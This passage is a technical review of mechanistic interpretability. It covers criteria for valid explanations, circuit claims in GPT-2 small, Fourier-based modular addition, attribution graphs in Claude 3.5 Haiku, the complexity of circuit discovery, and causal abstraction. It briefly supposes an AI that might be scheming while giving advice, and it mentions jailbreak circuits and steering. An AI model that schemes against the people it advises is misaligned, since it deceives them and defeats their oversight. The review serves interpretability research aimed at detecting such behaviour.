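The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network and not the system around it, such as the rule for choosing each word or the tools the model can use. Google DeepMind's investigation of Gemini and the shutdown script relied on the model's written reasoning, so its result would not qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider such work worthless, and they admit that this condition reflects how the field happened to develop.

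A valid explanation must also be ontic, meaning that the things it refers to exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but the aether does not exist. The explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it leads from cause to effect without gaps. "The metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" is true, but it states a law and leaves out the mechanism, which is that heated atoms vibrate more and so move further apart. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that its predictions could turn out to be wrong. The lookup table is falsifiable but has no causal steps, so it is not a valid explanation.

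For the intermediate steps, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a distribution $D$, to the extent that

$$s_i(x)\approx a_i(x)\quad\text{at every layer } i,\ \text{for } x\sim D,$$

where $a_i(x)$ are the network's activations at layer $i$ and $s_i(x)$ are the activations that the explanation gives for the same stage. The sorting story is behaviourally faithful. If it were explanatorily faithful, the sorted numbers would have to be somewhere in the hidden state. After $(3,1)$ the handmade network's hidden state is $(0,2)$, and after $(5,3)$ it is also $(0,2)$, so nobody could recover the sorted numbers from it. The subtraction account predicts both states exactly.

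The definition doesn't specify how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think no single threshold could work for all purposes, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They add that how to measure precision also depends on the interpreter's goals. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a closer match than someone who wants to steer a chatbot.

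They do believe there is something definite to match, an idealized account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned, which they call the ur-explanation. Their argument adapts a defence of scientific realism that says the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Networks predict new data very well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. By the same reasoning, a researcher's explanation that correctly predicts activations layer by layer is probably close to the ur-explanation.

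Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for layer-by-layer success is plausible, but it gives less support to their further claim that the ur-explanation is unique. They mention elsewhere that two teams studying networks trained on the same algorithmic task proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations seemed valid. At least one explanation must therefore have looked successful without being right.

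### Choosing between valid explanations

The formal record of a network's arithmetic matches the network perfectly at every layer, because it contains the activations themselves, and it meets all four conditions for validity. To explain what is still wrong with it, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true and so give a reason to prefer it. The paper collects these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and gives formulas for most of them.

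Let $E$ be an explanation and $d$ the data that someone used to find it. Accuracy is the probability $P(d\mid E)$ of that data if the explanation holds. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that was not available at the time. Co-explanation measures how much better $E$ predicts the observations together than one by one:

$$\log\frac{P(d\mid E)}{\prod_i P(d_i\mid E)}$$

An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it refers to, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Another virtue is nomologicity, the appeal to general laws.

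The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. If people can keep adjusting an explanation to fit whatever they observe, it explains little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call $E$ hard to vary if no small edit improves

$$\log P(d\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Consider the rule that the trained ten-weight network picks the smaller number, apart from one random error in 13,000 pairs. Treating the errors as random costs about 0.0012 bits per pair, or nearly 1,200 bits over a million pairs. Suppose that a clause of 200 bits could say exactly which near-ties the network gets wrong. Adding it would improve the score, so the original rule was not hard to vary. With only 10,000 pairs, the errors cost about 12 bits and the clause is not worth adding. Whether an explanation has this virtue can therefore depend on how much data people hold it to.

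Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. The formal record lacks all three. It is as complex as the weights, it predicts nothing new, and it is easy to vary, because small changes to single weights usually make little difference to performance. It also treats every input separately. They conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one.

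They also graded four interpretability methods against their list. Sparse autoencoders and circuits scored poorly on general laws and on unifying different phenomena. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a bound on performance that takes little compute to check, looked the most promising. These grades are the judgement of two people using their own rubric, and Jaburi has worked on compact proofs.

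The table applies each criterion to the four cases.

| Case | Simulatability | Use of knowledge about mechanisms | Abilities | Symmetries | Validity and virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One prediction only | Fails, since it contains no mechanism | Predicting | Fails for any realistic user | Not valid |
| Billion-node tree | One prediction only | Passes, if following its questions counts as knowledge | Predicting, and explaining single outputs | Fails for any realistic user | Valid in form, but far from simple |
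| Fluent but false rationale | Fails | Fails | Predicting, but not intervening | Passes inference equivariance if its predictions are right | Not faithful |
| Unreadable formal explanation | Fails | Unclear | None without a program | Fails for any realistic user | Valid but not good |

### Explanatory Optimism

A simple explanation may not exist, or may use concepts that people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ for those that humans understand. With effort, people could learn some of the concepts that are in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms.

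Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people unlimited time, memory aids and good explanations, but suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. They offer no argument that either form is true, and leave others to define the complexity class.

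There is some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers had not expected this method, but they understood it once they found it. Chess grandmasters also learned new concepts from AlphaZero. But these are successes, and nobody has a comparable list of failures. ARC's unexplained 432-weight network might count as a failure, or explaining it might just take a better idea.

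If even the weak form is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability would face obstacles it can't overcome, and its researchers should consider working on something else. People would also come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. If only the strong form is false, they think the field can go on. But this is limited reassurance about safety, because they suggest measuring "most" by the share of variance explained, and a very rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to that share, however harmful it is.

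### Whether a person has to understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can understand. They compare a model that gives only predictions to an oracle. If an AI recommends a stock, its record of good tips is some reason to buy, but an investor would also want to know about the business, especially if the AI might be scheming. They raise the same objection to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In their words, "Good explanations are compressions, not cryptography." A person who knows the reasons can judge whether they still apply when circumstances change.

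This view makes understanding depend on human limits. If Explanatory Optimism is false, some networks have no explanation of the required kind, however much anyone learns about them. Whether an explanation succeeds also varies from person to person, as with the student and the researcher. An explanation that has to satisfy people may also merely please them. Lipton warns that developers who optimize explanations to meet subjective demands could, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

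ARC instead treats an explanation as input to an algorithm. The algorithm takes the network's weights and the explanation, which ARC calls advice and writes $\pi$, and estimates some property of the network, such as its accuracy. ARC allows $\pi$ to be as large as the network itself, and no human has to be able to read it. ARC differs most on size from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want explanations to grow more slowly than the network.

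ARC's approach has the advantage of not relying on Explanatory Optimism. Even if a large network contains millions of small regularities with no shorter summary, an algorithm could use them all. Researchers can also judge the result without studying anyone's psychology, by checking how accurate the estimate is and how much computation it took. ARC scores explanations by surprise accounting, which counts in bits what had to be checked for the explanation and what remains unexplained. The size limit rules out most lookup tables, because a table for 100-bit inputs would be vastly larger than any network. It still allows advice that contains the right answer for the algorithm to print, so ARC also needs conditions on how the algorithm may use its advice.

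People would still need a reason to trust the algorithm, though perhaps only once rather than for every network. The greater drawback is that somebody has to choose which property to estimate. For the pneumonia model, an algorithm that estimated accuracy on the hospitals' own patients would correctly report high accuracy. A doctor who read that asthma lowers the predicted risk could see the danger at once. The algorithm would reveal it only if somebody thought to ask about asthma patients who don't get the more aggressive treatment.

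## Explanations of single small behaviours

Most published explanations of neural networks answer one question that the researchers picked in advance, such as how a language model predicts which of two names comes next in a certain kind of sentence. The answer is usually a circuit claim, meaning a claim that a circuit $C$ produces a behaviour $B$ on an input distribution $D$.

To make the claim precise, choose a score for the behaviour and let $F(M)$ be the average score of the whole network $M$ over $D$. Then ablate everything outside $C$, run the network again, and let $F(C)$ be the new average. The claim is that

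$$F(C)\ \ge\ s\cdot F(M)$$

for some stated share $s$, such as 0.87. Its truth can depend on which score the researchers chose, what they counted as a component, and what values they put in place of the ablated ones.

The value of $s$ can also depend on $D$, as in the ablations of ARC's handmade ten-weight network. Suppose the score is the correct logit minus the incorrect one. Keeping only the second hidden unit after the last number then gives $s=1$ if $D$ contains only pairs whose second number is smaller, and $s=0$ if it contains only pairs whose second number is larger.

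### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three tests for circuit claims, and later work still refers to these tests. The paper studied how GPT-2 small, a language model orders of magnitude smaller than the best models at the time, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

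The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and things. Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit of the two in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task. The two figures may measure different things, since the right name can be more probable than the repeated name but less probable than some third word.

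A model can do the task by finding the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which takes one head's output on a second sentence, with three unrelated names in place of the originals, and inserts it along one route through the network. If the score drops sharply, that route carried information the task needs.

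In the last step of the circuit, three "name mover" heads attend mostly to Mary and copy whatever name they attend to. Four other heads reduce their attention to John. These four depend on earlier heads, which detect that John has occurred before and pass on where. When the researchers changed only this position information, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the four heads. Changing which name was repeated, while keeping its position the same, had less than 8% of the effect of patching the four heads. So the early heads mainly pass on the position of the first John, and hardly any information about the name itself.

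#### Sufficiency

The first test is whether the circuit does the task without the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, but sufficiency is a clearer name, because a circuit can reach the right score by steps that the full network doesn't use. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammatical information. The difference between the full network's score and the circuit's, $|F(M)-F(C)|$, was 0.46 for the 26 heads, so the circuit kept 87% of the score.

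However, the researchers ablated only attention heads and left the MLP layers, the ordinary layers of neurons between the attention layers, in place. GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are ablated, so the 87% measures the 26 heads together with a large part of the network that nobody explained.

#### Completeness

A sufficient circuit may still leave out parts that the network uses. Suppose that a network contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either one works. Then $C_1$ is sufficient, but an explanation that mentions only $C_1$ misses half of the mechanism. To catch this, Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the network to stay similar when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of $C$, the incompleteness score

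$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. In the example, taking $K=C_1$ leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the network still works through $C_2$.

GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, and suspect that the heads exist because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

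A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a search that built up $K$ one component at a time, choosing each to raise the score, reached 3.09. This is 87% of the network's original score on the task, so some knockouts make the circuit and the network behave very differently. The sets the search found mixed heads from several classes and have no clear interpretation.

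#### Minimality

The whole network is always sufficient and complete, so there must also be a test for unnecessary parts. It asks whether each component $v$ makes a difference after some other set $K$ has gone:

$$\big|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

should be large for at least one $K$. The set $K$ matters because of redundancy. In the example with two identical circuits, removing a part of $C_1$ does nothing while $C_2$ is intact, but destroys the behaviour once $C_2$ is gone. Every head in Wang's circuit changed the score by at least 1% of its original value for some $K$. That is a low bar, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

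They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and without two heads that make the right answer less likely. Its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than that of the 26 heads. Sufficiency alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out real parts of the mechanism. Random knockouts showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search both circuits failed about equally badly.

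### Modular addition

About two months later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained the main computation of an entire network, though a far smaller one. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Like GPT-2, it is a transformer, but it has only one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

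It represents numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w=2\pi k/P$ and $P$ is the modulus. Adding $b$ rotates the point by a further $wb$. Since $P$ steps of angle $w$ make exactly $k$ full turns, sums that differ by $P$ land on the same point, so taking the remainder needs no separate step.

The network first converts each input into the sine and cosine of its angle. It then combines the two inputs by the identities

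$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

These need products, which no purely linear layer can compute. An attention head can, because it multiplies the information at each position by an amount of attention. In two of the heads, that amount is close to a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$, and the information it multiplies is also made of waves of that frequency. The neurons do the rest of the combining. Finally, the output weights compute a score for every possible answer $c$:

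$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This step is linear because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$ that the weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $P$.

#### An example with modulus 7

Take $a=3$, $b=6$ and $k=1$, so that $w=2\pi/7$. The sum is 9, and the right answer is 2. To two decimals, the cosine and sine are $-0.90$ and $0.43$ for $a$, and $0.62$ and $-0.78$ for $b$. The identities give

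$$\cos(9w)\approx(-0.90)(0.62)-(0.43)(-0.78)\approx-0.22,$$
$$\sin(9w)\approx(0.43)(0.62)+(-0.90)(-0.78)\approx0.97.$$

These are also the cosine and sine of $2w$, so $c=2$ scores 1. For $c=3$, the score is $(-0.22)(-0.90)+(0.97)(0.43)\approx0.62$. The table gives the scores of all seven answers, first with this frequency alone and then with others added.

| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=1,2$ | $k=1,2,3$ |
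|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its lead over the runner-up is only 0.38. The lead is 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the waves add up there, and elsewhere they partly cancel.

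With a modulus of 113, a single frequency is much less useful. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a tiny error could reverse their order. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.962, but scores −0.65 at $k=52$. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

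#### The evidence for the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network were periodic in the inputs. They then found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. Projecting the neuron activations onto those directions gives nearly the predicted quantities, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the projections. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

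The researchers used ablations to test whether the network depends on these quantities. When they removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose from about $2.4\cdot10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a uniform guess over 113 answers would get. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell by half, so the parts of the activations that the account leaves out make the network slightly worse overall. The account also leaves out some detail about single neurons, since 79 of the 512 are not well described by one frequency.

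This evidence has an advantage that Wang's lacks. There are only $113^2=12{,}769$ possible inputs, so anyone can test the network on all of them.

The account also explained grokking, the network's delayed and abrupt improvement on pairs outside its training examples. The network learned the training examples quickly but got other pairs wrong until around 10,000 passes through the data. By following the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for addition began to form after about 1,400 passes and grew gradually. The abrupt improvement came later, while the network was losing what it had memorized.

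Four more runs from different random starting weights produced the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies that differed from run to run. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, and that researchers have proposed rival explanations of how networks solve related tasks. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another, even for a task this small. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why training reliably produces Fourier features.

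### A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) later traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with Austin. The paper examines whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorized the answer.

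Researchers trained a replacement model that substitutes 30 million features for Claude's MLP neurons, and labelled the features by the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. They pruned the weak nodes and grouped the rest by hand. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. The Dallas features also promote Austin directly, so the model uses a shortcut as well as two-step reasoning.

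Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that an intermediate step matters to the answer. But some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the method holds activations at the chosen values up to a certain layer. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

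Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of Claude's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't match Claude's activations exactly, so each graph includes error nodes that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns for the prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why Claude attends where it does.

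Two later papers address parts of this. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier circuit tracing for its ad hoc human labels, and automate the grouping and description of features. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice) and could use them to steer the model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses the Circuit Performance Ratio, which measures how much performance a circuit recovers as the fraction of components in it grows. This is more informative than a single figure such as 87%, because a reader can see how much more performance a larger circuit would recover.

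### Why these explanations are within reach

All three cases concern a narrow behaviour that researchers can reduce to one score or one answer. GPT-2 small produces a distribution over possible next words, but Wang and colleagues only needed to explain the difference between the scores it gives to two names.

The researchers also chose the inputs, which they built from templates. Templates make it easy to write a second sentence that differs from the first in exactly one respect, as an intervention requires. With ordinary text from the internet, it's often unclear what the matching sentence would be.

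Finally, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could write down candidate algorithms and look for their intermediate steps. Nobody has a list of such steps for giving good advice. These conditions don't guarantee success, though. Nobody fully understands ARC's 432-weight network, even though it also has a narrow task, a formally specified input distribution and known right answers.

### Other inputs and the rest of the network

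A claim about a circuit covers only the distribution on which it was tested. Wang and colleagues showed this with sentences outside their templates, such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." followed by John giving a bottle of milk to someone. The circuit works by excluding repeated names, but here both names occur twice, so excluding them leaves no answer. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such cases, up from 0.7% on the templates. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

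Wang and colleagues used the circuit to work out where to look for this weakness, which counts in its favour. But they say that someone could have found these examples without it, and they don't fully understand how the model handles them. In these examples, the heads that steer attention away from John also attend to the second Mary, which never happened in the sentences they had analysed.

We also learn little from a circuit claim about the components outside the circuit. Ablating the other 118 heads showed that GPT-2 small can do without most of their contribution on these sentences, but they may be essential for nearly everything else the model does. The role of a head inside the circuit may also be specific to the task. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated pattern, but here the model uses their output to locate the first John.

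Researchers who set up the analysis differently can also get different circuits for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. A high value of $s$ doesn't show which circuit is the right description, as Wang's smaller circuit demonstrated.

### The problem of adding up

Explaining many single behaviours would not be enough to explain a whole model, because researchers would also need to know what happens when several circuits are active at once. If they had a thousand circuits, each sufficient on its own distribution, there would be 499,500 pairs to consider, as well as larger groups.

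Interactions of this kind are common in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways for almost every prompt they investigated. In one jailbreak, they found one circuit for complying with the request and another for refusing it. Explaining each circuit separately wouldn't show which one determines the response.

The shares of behaviour that circuits preserve don't add up either. If a network has two identical circuits, each preserves 100% of the behaviour on its own, and so do both together. Adding real components can even worsen the match with the full network. In Wang's results, the 26-head circuit's score was further from the model's than the smaller circuit's score was. Some of the extra heads work against the right answer, and their effect depends on which other components are active.

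The explanations also leave part of each behaviour unexplained. The missing 13% of an average score could be concentrated on a few inputs, and the inputs that trigger a rare catastrophe probably lie outside every distribution that anyone thought to study. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would therefore be only very modest evidence that the model isn't dangerous.

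Labour is another limit. A trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from one attribution graph in an hour or two, not counting further testing. At an hour and a half each, 10,000 prompts would take one person more than seven years. The kind of automation Arora and colleagues propose could greatly shorten this, but it would not by itself provide a rule for combining the results.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

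Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how much computation it takes to find a good circuit in a multi-layer perceptron, a network made only of ordinary layers like the MLP layers in GPT-2. In their simplest problem, someone supplies a network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and wants a circuit with

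$$|C|\le u\quad\text{and}\quad C(x)=M(x),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of neurons in the circuit and all the others are set to zero.

Checking a proposed circuit takes one run. Finding one takes much more computation, because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about $2\times10^{43}$. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as many well-known search problems. No known algorithm solves every case of any of these problems in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

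That result concerns a single input. Finding a circuit that agrees with the network on every possible input is harder still, because just checking a candidate may require searching for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that controls the output when someone patches in activations from another input.

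A sufficient circuit is minimal if removing any neurons from it would make it insufficient. Researchers can find a weaker kind of circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, with a reasonable amount of computation. A quasi-minimal circuit is only guaranteed to contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one after another until the output changes, then put the last one back. If removing all the neurons would change the output, this procedure always works, and it needs at most 1,000 runs for a network with 1,000 neurons. The circuit may still contain many superfluous neurons, since the procedure stops the first time the output changes.

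Continuing past that break may not produce a minimal circuit. Two neurons may cancel each other, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. No one yet knows whether there is an efficient way to find a minimal circuit of any size.

Adolfi and colleagues think existing automated methods mostly find quasi-minimal circuits. A well-known method by Conmy and colleagues goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has a small enough effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems. It should therefore leave in unnecessary parts and do much better on some tasks than on others, and experimenters have reported both.

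Researchers can still translate the single-input problem into a logical satisfiability problem and use solvers that often perform well in practice, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. They can also check whether a behaviour survives every possible knockout within a small group of neurons. A group of 20 has about a million subsets, which is few enough to check in a small network. This could uncover redundancy like that of GPT-2's backup heads if someone already suspects where it is.

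These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. People can also shrink the search by using larger components, as Wang and colleagues did when they chose attention heads over neurons. But each component then needs its own explanation, and Wang and colleagues still can't fully explain why the heads that steer attention away from John attend where they do.

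## The claim that a network carries out a given algorithm

Researchers who have found a circuit usually also describe what its parts compute and in what order. The account of modular addition, for instance, describes an algorithm. Claiming that a network carries out an algorithm means more than claiming that the two give the same answers. The sorting explanation of ARC's handmade ten-weight network matches all of the network's answers but is still false. Causal abstraction is an attempt to define the stronger claim by what happens when someone interferes with the computation partway through.

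### Intervening on the network and on the algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. A network is already a causal model whose variables are its activations. The algorithm is a much smaller causal model, and people can say what its variables mean.

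Two maps connect them. The map $\tau$ takes all the activations from a run of the network and returns a value for every variable of the algorithm. The map $\omega$ takes an intervention on the network and returns the matching intervention on the algorithm. Let $N_i(x)$ be the network's activations on input $x$ under intervention $i$, and let $A_j(x)$ be the values of the algorithm's variables under intervention $j$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

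$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=A_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, someone intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) credits this condition to Rubenstein and colleagues and includes a third map, for cases where the two models represent their inputs differently.

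Versions of the definition differ in which maps $\tau$ they allow. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and $\tau$ computes each variable's value from its group alone.

The handmade network is small enough that we can check every intervention on its final hidden state. Take an algorithm with one intermediate variable, $D=q-p$, that outputs "first" if $D$ is positive and "second" if it is negative. Let $\tau$ compute $D$ from the final hidden state as $h_1-h_2$. On $(3,1)$ the state is $(0,2)$, so $D=-2$, and both the network and the algorithm output "second". If we overwrite the state with $(5,1)$, which no input produces, the logits become $(4,-4)$ and the network outputs "first", as does the algorithm with $D$ set to 4. The two agree for every state because the first logit is always $h_1-h_2$. The claim that the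 network sorts the numbers fails this test, because no map can recover the sorted numbers from the final state.

### Swapping a partial sum

Nobody can check every possible intervention on a large network, so researchers replace some of its activations with those it produces on other inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The proposed algorithm first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$. The hypothesis must also specify where the network stores $S$. Suppose it is in the activations at some location $L$.

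An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is $(1,2,3)$, for which the network normally outputs 6, and the source is $(4,5,6)$, for which $S=9$. Running the algorithm on the base with $S$ set to 9 gives $9+3=12$. The researcher then runs the network on the source, records the activations at $L$, and runs the network on the base with those activations replacing its own at $L$. If $L$ holds $S$ and the rest of the network uses it as the algorithm does, the output is 12.

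That result would rule out some alternatives, but not all of them. The source exceeds the base by 3 in every position, so replacing any two of the three digits raises the total to 12. A source of $(4,6,9)$ separates the possibilities:

| What $L$ holds | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,6,9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 19 |
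| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For a set $P$ of pairs with base $x$ and source $x'$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\mathbf{1}\big\{N_{L\leftarrow L(x')}(x)=A_{S\leftarrow S(x')}(x)\big\},$$

where $L(x')$ and $S(x')$ are the values that $L$ and $S$ take on the source, and $N$ and $A$ here stand for the final outputs alone.

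Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs, and a computer can test them all. If the network matches the algorithm on every pair, and passes the corresponding test for $c$ at a second location, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, as Geiger and colleagues show. A lower score should be compared with a baseline, because a network that adds correctly but never uses $L$ will still match on the 6.7% of pairs where base and source have the same $S$. When $S$ has only two possible values, as in many experiments, that baseline is around 50%.

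The same team tried the method on networks that judge how two sentences are related, for instance whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The dataset's correct answers came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results in a tree, so the researchers already had a candidate algorithm to test for. BERT, a language model they trained further on this task, answered 88.5% of the test set correctly, and its internal structure partly matched the algorithm's. A simpler recurrent network answered 46.3% correctly and showed no such structure.

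A network may also spread a variable over many neurons that carry other information too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this case with distributed alignment search. An alignment map $\phi$, usually a rotation, turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with their values on the source input, then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations. Gradient descent finds $\phi$ while the network's weights stay fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a search of this kind.

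### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also replaces activations, but with ones that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. If $L$ holds only $a+b$, replacing its activations on the base $(1,2,3)$ with those on $(0,3,8)$ should leave the output at 6, because the first two digits add up to 3 in both. The researcher draws such inputs at random. The location that supposedly holds $c$ gets its activations from another random input ending in 3. Any part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets activations from inputs drawn without restriction. The score depends on how much the average loss rises.

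All these replacements must be made in the same run. Suppose the network never uses $L$. Replacing the activations at $L$ alone would leave the output at 6, and the false hypothesis would seem to pass. But a full scrub also replaces the activations that carry the sum, because the hypothesis implies they don't matter, and the output would then usually be wrong.

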